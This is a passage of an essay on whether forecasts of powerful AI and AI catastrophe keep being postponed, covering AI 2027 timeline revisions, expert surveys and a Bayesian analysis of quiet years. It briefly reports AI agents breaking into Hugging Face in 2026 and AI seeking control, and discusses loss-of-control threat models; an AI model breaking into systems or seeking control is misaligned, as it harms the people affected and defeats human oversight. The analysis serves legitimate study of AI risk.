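| Hinton on timing | May 2023, repeated August 2025 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Too early to judge; the range opens in 2028, or in 2030 on the later statement |
| Hinton on behaviour, in MIT Sloan | 2023 | AI will seek control as a step towards other goals | Partly borne out by the 2026 break-ins; no bid for lasting power |
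| The Future Society | 2023 | Models above 10^23 FLOP could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned | Limit set too low; such models were already in public use |
| Stop AI, reported claim | Unknown | Any model above 10^23 FLOP risks sudden extinction | Unconfirmed; a false alarm if the group said it |
| Stop AI, press release | July 2025 | Danger "might well be imminent"; o3 is "potentially AGI" | o3 was not AGI; no catastrophe |
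| AI help for would-be makers of biological weapons | 2023 onwards | Chatbots will let novices do dangerous laboratory work | No benefit found with mid-2025 models; open for later ones |

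## Have forecasts of powerful AI kept moving later?

Most of the well-documented forecast dates for powerful AI have moved earlier since 2020. The comparison with Lucy fits only if forecasters put powerful AI further off each time they return to the question. Some have done so, notably in the twentieth century and again during 2025. But *AI 2027*, which newspapers described as postponing doomsday, moved its dates earlier again within months.

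The record of twentieth-century forecasts is poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Both dates passed without such a machine.

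In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts and amateurs gave similar dates. This is probably the best historical evidence for the objection, since a date that is always about twenty years away reflects the forecaster more than AI.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who also reasoned from the computing power of the brain, said in about 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s. The project, which Kokotajlo leads, thinks all three did well compared with their contemporaries. That seems generous to Moravec, whose first date was wrong, and it seems too early to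 judge the other two.

More recent forecasts based on computing power have tended to move earlier. Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer figures the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Surveys and Metaculus

Several surveys have asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance by about 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and by 2042 in the latest, which collected its answers in December 2024 but was published in September 2026. The date moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years.

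Each of these dates is less reliable than it looks. Campanella (2024) reported 2047 as the date when AI would beat humans at any cognitive task, based on a survey of nearly 3,000 experts. But the same survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. AI Futures Project points out that the answers also depended heavily on whether the question named a year and asked for a probability or named a probability and asked for a year.

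The trend is more trustworthy than the predicted dates because the surveys used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. But the respondents differed between surveys, so part of the shift may come from who replied.

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later over 2025 and 2026, reaching August 2028 by late July 2026. The question asks for a single system that can pass a kind of Turing test, do well at a reading test and a school maths exam, and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a computer game from 1984. Current models do research mathematics, so some of the delay may reflect doubt about whether anyone will bother to put one system through all four tests. The median also moves later as time passes, even without new evidence, because each month without the event rules out the earliest dates.

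Respectable sources therefore give 2028, 2042 and 2116 for things that a newspaper might well call AGI. By choosing which of these dates to compare, someone could make AGI seem to be getting closer or further away. To tell whether a forecast has really moved, we need the same people to answer roughly the same question year after year, as the *AI 2027* team has done.

### What the authors of AI 2027 believed

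When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland published the scenario in April 2025, their median forecasts for AGI were 2028 and 2031 respectively, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). So neither man thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

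They chose 2027 because it was the mode of their forecast, the most likely year. A scenario has to be set in some year, and the most likely one is a sensible choice. But the mode can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the remaining 45 per cent spread over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 per cent.

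Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* remarked that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. (The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so he wasn't a neutral judge.)

At the end of December 2025 the project released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. With mid-range assumptions, the old model gave 2027 or 2028 and the new one 2032. The forecasters said the date moved mostly because they had rethought how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding, and now expected a smaller speed-up. They said this mattered more than any new evidence about AI itself.

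Lifland had never fully believed the old model. His own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the model gave December 2028. After the update, his median for automated coding was mid-2032, but his uncertainty was wide. He put a 10 per cent chance on it by mid-2027 and reached 90 per cent only by 2085.

The press described the revised forecast as a postponement of catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the forecast for AI that codes by itself had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence following in 2034. Inc's headline said Kokotajlo predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, which was wrong even about the scenario, where people survive until about 2030.

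In January 2026 the authors published a correction saying they had never been confident about 2027. They said several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which makes the delay look longer than it was. The newspapers had also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Lifland's. The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently. But The Independent had quoted Kokotajlo as saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so readers of at least one article could have noticed the mistake.

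The correction also gave the authors' medians for AGI going back years:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

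Kokotajlo's first entry is a guess from an old answer on Metaculus, and his second is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

The forecasts did move later, though the newspapers exaggerated the delay. In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts would have given critics a better example of the repeated postponement they object to. In December 2022 he thought AGI was about four and a half years away, and in January 2026 he thought it was nearly five years away, so after three years it was no closer by his estimate.

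Over a longer period, the complaint fails because both forecasters' dates moved earlier overall. Lifland's date was 39 years away in 2021, about 14 years away at the start of 2024 and nine years away in January 2026. Kokotajlo's moved earlier by roughly four decades between 2018 and 2022, before it slipped by three or four years.

### The dates come forward again

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved forecasts of powerful AI earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Both forecasters' medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

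They had two main reasons, both about time horizons. METR measures a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 or 80 per cent success rate. Newer models' horizons had kept growing fast, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

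A simple calculation shows roughly what each change was worth:

wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

If the present horizon is one hour and a year's work is 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's old figures give a wait of 69 months. The faster doubling time cuts that to 50, and the lower requirement cuts it to 44. (The project's own model gives earlier dates because it lets progress accelerate.) On these numbers, about three-quarters of the shortening came from the measured trend. The rest came from Kokotajlo deciding that his earlier requirement was too high, which a critic can reasonably find less convincing.

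The authors also graded their scenario and found that its predictions for 2025 had come true at roughly 65 per cent of the pace it described. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75. The authors calculated that at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, some 27 months after publication. That implies about 20 months at the scenario's full pace. At 60 per cent of that pace, it would take about 34 months, until early 2028.

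The authors graded their own predictions and dropped some of the older ones between the two gradings, so part of the improvement from 65 to 75 per cent may come from the change in what they counted.

Their overall dates moved only slightly earlier in August, but they added two new ways of estimating them, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up:

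wait = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. But nobody knows the present speed-up very well. Anthropic's employees put it at about fourfold in an internal survey. With that figure, and a doubling time of 3.5 months derived from the same surveys, the wait is only nine months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was a speed-up of 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and this gives 44 months. The forecast therefore ranges from the spring of 2027 to the spring of 2030, depending mostly on which group of programmers the speed-up estimate comes from.

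Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods agreed. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit what they already thought, which is a good reason not to treat the methods as independent. They also said that from then on they would give dates on the assumption that AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible. If companies or governments slow it down, a date can pass without showing that the forecast was wrong.

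### November 2026

The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. METR had estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They estimated that this put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August they had said the world was behind it.

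All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

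The delay that made the news came in December 2025, when the forecasters pushed their dates back mainly because they had come to expect less help from AI in speeding up research. Eleven months later they brought the dates forward because METR reported much more help than they had expected. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November. If METR is right, the postponement was a mistake and the original dates were closer to the truth.

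Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. Mother Jones notes that the estimate rests on scores in well-specified tests. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research there but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Lifland and his colleagues wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

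In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the earlier dates are an improvement but gives a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He worries that some people are treating the fastest case as the normal one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he was more annoyed that anyone had been surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom the *AI 2027* team often consults, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

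In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that forecasters are looking at the wrong evidence, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and real research is messy. He uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the work that people give to AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could handle with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied, and the gap was widening.

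Naam and METR could both be right, because they looked at different companies and measured different things. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do the messy work too, so his evidence counts against the November dates. He also said that many of the forecasters' predictions had been "stunningly accurate".

### Who was too fast and who was too slow

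The complaint about moving dates assumes that forecasters as a group expect too much too soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) tested this assumption against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which compares predictions by AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on questions such as geopolitics). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself.

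| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
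| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

In mathematics, progress came sooner than nearly everyone had forecast. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a great open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was among the few who predicted it, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

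Todd blames some of his errors on not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also misread the early scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20, so an AI that scores almost nothing on a test may be only a few doublings from a high score.

Todd's verdict has limits, because he scored his own predictions, he had argued publicly for AGI by 2030, and many of the questions concern benchmarks, where AI does best. The result also depends on the period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters as a whole had overshot on its questions for 2025, though its author didn't think this should change their minds much. But the Forecasting Research Institute reached a conclusion similar to Todd's about its own panel. It said in 2026 that recent benchmark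 results suggested the median expert, who put AGI in 2050 assuming it arrives this century, was substantially underestimating progress.

The heads of AI companies, by contrast, have predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Anthropic later reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, 14 months after he spoke, and Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers. His forecast was much too early, but anyone who had dismissed it as a sales pitch would have been further from the truth by 2026. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders promise something in six months, it takes six to 18 months.

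Anthropic has made a bigger forecast, that something like AGI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to have clearly falsified it by the middle of that year. It also criticizes Anthropic for sometimes writing "we expect" and sometimes sounding much less sure. This inconsistency will make it harder to judge whether the forecast failed.

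Sceptics' predictions can be checked too. Dan Luu, a programmer who had earlier checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found most of them wrong, later checked those of Ed Zitron, the AI sceptic he saw people cite most. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reports that Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and that its revenue then rose 22 per cent in 2025 and 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", which Luu considers plainly false.

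Luu got his list of predictions from ChatGPT, read the original posts and threw out claims that nobody could test, so it isn't a random sample. He was fair enough to defend Zitron on one count. A critic on Reddit had accused him of wrongly predicting OpenAI's collapse, when he had said that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. (Luu didn't give him credit for that either, since it would be true of almost any company that loses money.)

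Zitron is one vocal sceptic, and we can't infer much about more careful sceptics from his record. But Luu noticed that someone who keeps predicting the end of AI progress can do the same thing as optimists like Kurzweil, and follow each failed prediction with a similar one for a later date. People who raise the Lucy-and-football objection against doomers seldom mention that sceptics can postpone their predictions too.

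### Capability and transformation

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, thinks people in the AI industry have clearly been right that AI would get much better very fast. But they also predicted that AI would transform the world, and about that he asks, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" He finds their absence odder as AI gets better.

*AI 2027* fits his distinction quite well. For early 2026, it predicted the automation of coding, and its authors consider that prediction very close to what happened. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at around $65 billion. But it also predicted that the Chinese state would merge the country's AI projects and seize computing power in mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened. Its biggest error was about how much the public would care, although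 its authors suspect they chose a poor survey to measure this.

Todd and most of the people he scored got the second kind of forecast right, because they expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The wrong forecasts came from people who promised or feared a transformed economy within a couple of years.

A catastrophe would be something that AI does to the world, so a good record of predicting AI's exam scores only partly supports a prediction of catastrophe. Economic adoption is also an imperfect guide. Companies adopt AI slowly because managers have to approve it, staff have to learn it and customers have to want it, but AI can do harm without any of this, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

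## How much should a year without catastrophe lower the estimate?

For most forecasts, a year without an AI catastrophe is only weak evidence that none is coming. Its strength depends on how likely the forecaster thought a catastrophe was in that year. Someone who expected one within five years should change their mind quickly, while someone who thought it could come at any time this century has learned very little.

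Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. Let p be the probability, at the start, that a catastrophe will ever come. Let S(t) be the chance, supposing that one is coming, that it still hasn't come after t years. After t quiet years, the probability that it will come is

P(catastrophe | none by t) = p × S(t) ÷ (p × S(t) + 1 − p)

Years can pass without catastrophe either because one is coming but hasn't arrived, which has probability p × S(t), or because none was ever coming, which has probability 1 − p. The formula divides the first probability by the sum of the two, which is equivalent to multiplying the prior odds of catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of S(t).

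### The letter in the desk

People find this sort of calculation surprisingly hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 students in Massachusetts problems like this one. You are looking for a letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that your assistant put it in one of the eight drawers of your desk, with each drawer equally likely. You open the drawers one at a time and so far have found nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

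The easiest way to get the answer is to imagine that the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and that the letter is certainly in one of the ten, so each drawer starts with a 10 per cent chance. After you find four drawers empty, six remain, and you can open four of those. The chance that the letter is in one of those four is therefore four in six, or 67 per cent, and the chance that it is in the next drawer you open is one in six.

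| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

So the searcher should become less confident that the letter is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. Only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right, and none got a full set of numbers right.

Many students kept the probability that the letter was in the desk at 80 per cent, however many drawers turned out to be empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" They had all taken some statistics and learned that earlier coin flips don't affect the next one, and they seem to have wrongly applied this to the desk. Someone makes the same mistake by saying that a catastrophe that hasn't happened by the predicted date is exactly as likely as it ever was.

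Other students subtracted ten percentage points from their estimate for every empty drawer. That leaves 10 per cent after seven drawers, when the right answer is 33. They were right to lower the estimate after each failure, but they lowered it too much. Critics make roughly the same mistake when they treat a few missed dates as having eliminated most of the danger.

Imagining the locked drawers helped. When Falk and colleagues put the problem that way to two later groups, 163 people in all, many solved it. But none of them then solved an analogous problem about waiting for a late-night bus that might have stopped running. This is a bit discouraging, because waiting for a catastrophe is more like waiting for a bus than searching a desk.

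### Thirty years of AI

To apply the sum to AI, replace the drawers with years. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and spreads it evenly over the next 30 years. After five quiet years, a sixth of the dangerous period has gone, so S is 25/30 and her estimate becomes

(0.5 × 25/30) ÷ (0.5 × 25/30 + 0.5) = 45 per cent

After 25 years without a catastrophe, her overall estimate is 14 per cent. But the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year rises from 1.7 per cent at the start to 1.8 per cent after five years and 2.9 per cent after 25. She should therefore be less worried overall but more worried about the next year. Similarly, police searching a neighbourhood for an escaped prisoner have good reason to get more nervous at each door, even as they come to doubt that he is in the neighbourhood.

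Graham Greene wrote a story with roughly these odds. His Dr Fischer invites six rich guests to pull Christmas crackers from a barrel, and tells them that five contain cheques for two million francs and one contains a bomb. He might be lying about the bomb, so we can start with a 50 per cent chance that there is one, and treat each cracker as five years. The chance falls to 45 per cent after one harmless cracker and to 14 per cent after five.

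One guest, Mrs Montgomery, pushes in to go first because she thinks the odds will only get worse. Falk and colleagues point out that going first doesn't improve her chances. Before anyone pulls, every place in the queue carries the same one-in-twelve chance of death, since the later guests may never have to take their turn. Similarly, our forecaster doesn't think today that the thirtieth year is more dangerous than the first, and it will look more dangerous only after people have survived the other 29.

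A forecaster who put the whole 50 per cent into the first five years is in a much worse position. Her estimate falls to 44 per cent after one quiet year and 17 per cent after four, and after five it is zero. Here she is beside two more cautious forecasters, who all start at 50 per cent:

| Quiet years | All within 5 years | Evenly over 30 years | Evenly over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 45% | 49% |
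| 10 | 0% | 40% | 47% |
| 25 | 0% | 14% | 43% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 41% |

A quiet year counts at least a little against the concern if the forecaster thought that year carried any risk, and it counts for more the narrower the range of years she forecast. After each quiet year, she multiplies her odds that a catastrophe is coming by one minus the chance she gave it of coming that year, assuming that it was coming and hadn't come already. For the 30-year forecaster, the first quiet year multiplies the odds by 29/30, or about 0.97, and the twenty-sixth multiplies them by 4/5, a much larger proportional drop.

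In her case the early years tell her so little that almost any other news can outweigh them. Evidence that is just 4 per cent likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't will cancel out a quiet first year. If she had made her forecast when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the four quiet years since then would have taken her from 50 per cent to 46. Critics are right that she should have moved, but most of them seem to have a bigger move in mind. (This is the effect on the danger alone, and leaves aside what missed dates do to her reputation.)

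A forecaster who started at 50 per cent and then lived through 25 quiet years could reasonably say she had worried too much, but a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years would still be one of the most important facts about the world.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts of when AI will arrive. Gwern Branwen, the writer who put Falk's chapter online, suggested in *hope function* treating each year as a drawer in which AI might turn up. He thought this would "defuse a common scoffing criticism of past technological forecasting". The criticism is roughly that people have been wrong about AI before, so they look silly for still expecting it.

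He is right about people who allowed plenty of time. Someone who in 1965 gave machines a 90 per cent chance of matching people within a century, spread evenly over those years, should still have put the chance at 88 per cent in 1985 and would put it at about 78 per cent in 2026. But the formula does not help Herbert Simon, who in 1965 allowed only twenty years, because all twenty had passed by 1985 without such machines.

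### Does a long wait bring the danger closer?

In each of these examples, the chance for the next drawer or the next year rises because fewer drawers or years remain. A worried forecaster can use this reasoning to say that every quiet year brings the catastrophe nearer, but it works only if something sets a last possible date for the catastrophe.

Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has already searched and may open the same ones again. She never runs out of drawers to try, so each failure lowers both the chance that the item is in any of them and the chance that she will find it in the next one. The equivalent for AI is a risk that, if it's real, stays the same every year with no final date. If that risk is one in thirty a year and we again start from a 50 per cent chance that it is real, the estimate after 25 years without catastrophe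 is 30 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the forecaster with a 30-year limit. But the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year has dropped from 1.7 per cent to 1.0 per cent.

Anyone who says that a catastrophe is overdue needs a reason to think it had to happen by a certain date. For AI, the obvious reason is that it gets more capable every year, but that may show only that the danger is growing.

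The size of the yearly risk is also uncertain, and years without catastrophe reduce some parts of that uncertainty more than others. Branwen's notes to Falk and colleagues quote a simple model from *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They asked when AI would arrive, given that it hadn't in the 56 years since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field more or less began. They imagined that a coin toss decides each year whether AI arrives, and that nobody knows how the coin is weighted.

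If AI had a one-in-ten chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 years in a row without it would have been only 0.3 per cent. If the chance were one in a hundred, 56 such years would have been slightly more likely than not. The long wait was therefore strong evidence that AI wasn't likely in any given year, but it was weak evidence about whether the expected wait was 200 years or two million. Similarly, years without catastrophe quickly make it hard to believe that one is imminent, but they do rather little to weaken the claim that one will happen eventually.

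Muehlhauser and Salamon admitted that the answer depends on when one starts counting. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for problems like this, shows how much. If every weighting of the coin is equally likely at the start, then after n blank years the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

There have been 70 years without an AI catastrophe since 1956, which puts the chance for next year at 1.4 per cent. Counting only the three years since the release of GPT-4 in 2023 raises it to 20 per cent. Nobody should believe the 20 per cent, because with so few years it comes almost entirely from the assumption about the coin. But changing the starting point changed the estimate by a factor of 14, which no single quiet year could do, so it matters a great deal which years belong in the count.

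### Only some years are a test

The world's survival in 1975 is no evidence that AI is safe, because the pocket calculators of the time could not have ended it. People who hold the concern say much the same about most years so far. They think AI could cause a catastrophe only after it passes some level of capability, so everyone should expect no catastrophe before then.

This is their best reply, and it changes the calculation. The single number p combined uncertainty about when AI will pass the level with uncertainty about how dangerous it will be once it has. Suppose AI is certain to pass the level within the next 30 years, with every year equally likely. Suppose also that AI above the level has a 50 per cent chance of being deadly, and that if it is, the catastrophe follows almost at once. These assumptions give the same result as the 30-year forecast, which is 45 per cent after five years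 without catastrophe.

But it gives 45 per cent only if nobody can tell whether AI has passed the level. If we know that it hasn't, then nobody has yet tested how dangerous such AI is, and the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. If we know that it has, the catastrophe ought to have happened already, and the estimate should be zero. The 45 per cent is an average of these cases. After five quiet years there is a 91 per cent chance that the level is still ahead and a 9 per cent chance that AI has passed it harmlessly, and

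0.91 × 50 + 0.09 × 0 ≈ 45

So people who disagree about what a year without catastrophe means often disagree, without noticing it, about whether AI had reached the dangerous level by then.

Years in which AI stays below the level are still evidence about timing. In the example, AI at first had a one-in-three chance of passing the level within ten years. If it hasn't done so after five, its chance of passing by the original date is five in 25, or 20 per cent. Someone who had been planning for a catastrophe in that decade can worry a bit less, but has no new reason to think that powerful AI will be safe when it comes.

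Above the level, quiet years count in full. How much each one counts depends on how soon a disaster would follow, and "almost at once" was a harsh assumption. A dangerous AI might need several years to gain enough influence to do much harm, or might wait for a good opportunity. Let h be the chance of catastrophe in each year above the level, supposing that such AI is dangerous. Then after k quiet years above it,

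P(dangerous | k quiet years above the level) = p(1 − h)^k ÷ (p(1 − h)^k + 1 − p)

The years below the level have dropped out of the formula. Starting from 50 per cent, it gives:

| Quiet years above the level | h = 5% | h = 20% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 44% | 33% |
| 5 | 44% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 37% | 10% | 0.1% |

Ten years of very powerful AI without a catastrophe would almost entirely reassure someone who expected a quick disaster, but would leave someone who expected a slow one still fairly worried. Proponents therefore need to say both which level of AI capability they consider dangerous and how long after reaching it they would expect a disaster.

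The claim that years below the level are no evidence about the danger needs a qualification. Many people who hold the concern expect smaller troubles first, and count the break-ins of 2026 as evidence for their view. That is legitimate, but to avoid counting only the evidence they like, they must also treat a year without such incidents as evidence against it. Suppose they think an incident of that kind has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given year if AI is heading somewhere dangerous, and a 25 per cent chance if it isn't. Starting from even odds, an incident raises their estimate to 67 per cent, and a year without one lowers it to 40 per cent. Someone who expects catastrophe to come without any warning can ignore uneventful years only if he also ignores the break-ins.

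There is also the possibility that a year only looks quiet. Permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe, and people might not notice it for a while, just as a careless searcher can miss a letter in the right drawer. This turns out to matter less than one might think. If people would miss a catastrophe one time in five, then five quiet years take the 30-year forecaster to 46 per cent instead of 45. (A catastrophe that killed everyone would also leave nobody to count it, which is a different puzzle.)

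### The level that nobody names

All this depends on knowing where the dangerous level is, and critics complain that nobody will tell them. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with a lot of money in technology companies, asked in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" He thought that such questions mostly got no answer beyond "You can't prove it won't happen!" Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that he wanted people to stop "freaking out".

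Andreessen's motives are easy to guess, but the question is a good one, and other critics have pressed it since. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that one would expect Yudkowsky and Soares's book, given its title, to be full of evidence that building superintelligence would kill everyone, but they found that it wasn't. They have a stake in this too, since they work at Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay begins by noting that critics think their work will destroy the world.

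Yudkowsky had more or less conceded the point about the level, at least for AGI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), while discussing an old prediction of strong AI for 2010, he wrote that the timing depends on three things: how much computing power is available, which people can graph; progress in algorithms and in the science of thinking, which is much harder to measure; and how much computing power AGI would need, given what people know at the time, which he considered completely unknown. He thought that not knowing even one of these was enough to ruin a prediction. If nobody knows what AGI requires, presumably nobody knows what a catastrophe requires either.

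This is honest, and it's a strong argument against naming dates. But it also lets the proponent conclude, whenever a company releases a stronger model and nothing terrible happens, that the model was below the dangerous level. If he can say this after every release, every year counts as below that level, S(t) is always 1, and the formula always returns the p he started with. He may be right about AI, but like the student who held the desk at 80 per cent, he can no longer cite the formula to show that he is responding to the evidence.

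S(t) is the chance that a catastrophe hasn't happened by time t, supposing that one is coming. He can reasonably set it at 1 for last year only if he believed at the time that there was no chance of a catastrophe that year. If he said in January that the next model might kill everyone, he gave it some chance of being above the level, and he has to lower his estimate when the model turns out to be harmless.

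Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real. If it is, he thinks each new model has a one-in-five chance of causing the catastrophe, given that no earlier model has. One harmless model should lower his estimate to 44 per cent, and five should lower it to 25. After each one he can say that the model must have been below the dangerous level, and he may be right, but his estimate should still fall because he said beforehand that the model might be above it.

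Paul Christiano gave no figure when he warned about the six months to May 2027, but suppose someone thinks a disaster or coup of the kind he feared has a 50 per cent chance of ever happening, including a 10 per cent chance of happening in those six months. If the six months pass without one, the estimate should fall to about 44 per cent, a bigger drop than the 30-year forecaster should make in five years.

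The Future Society and Stop AI have both named a level of capability they consider dangerous, so critics exaggerate when they say that nobody does. Stop AI's level was roughly that of GPT-4, and by November 2026 people had been using GPT-4 and comparable models for about three and a half years. If dangerous models at that level would bring a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, someone who was initially 50 per cent confident that such models are dangerous should be 31 per cent confident after that long without a catastrophe. Other people are understandably reluctant to name a level, since doing so gives critics something to use against them.

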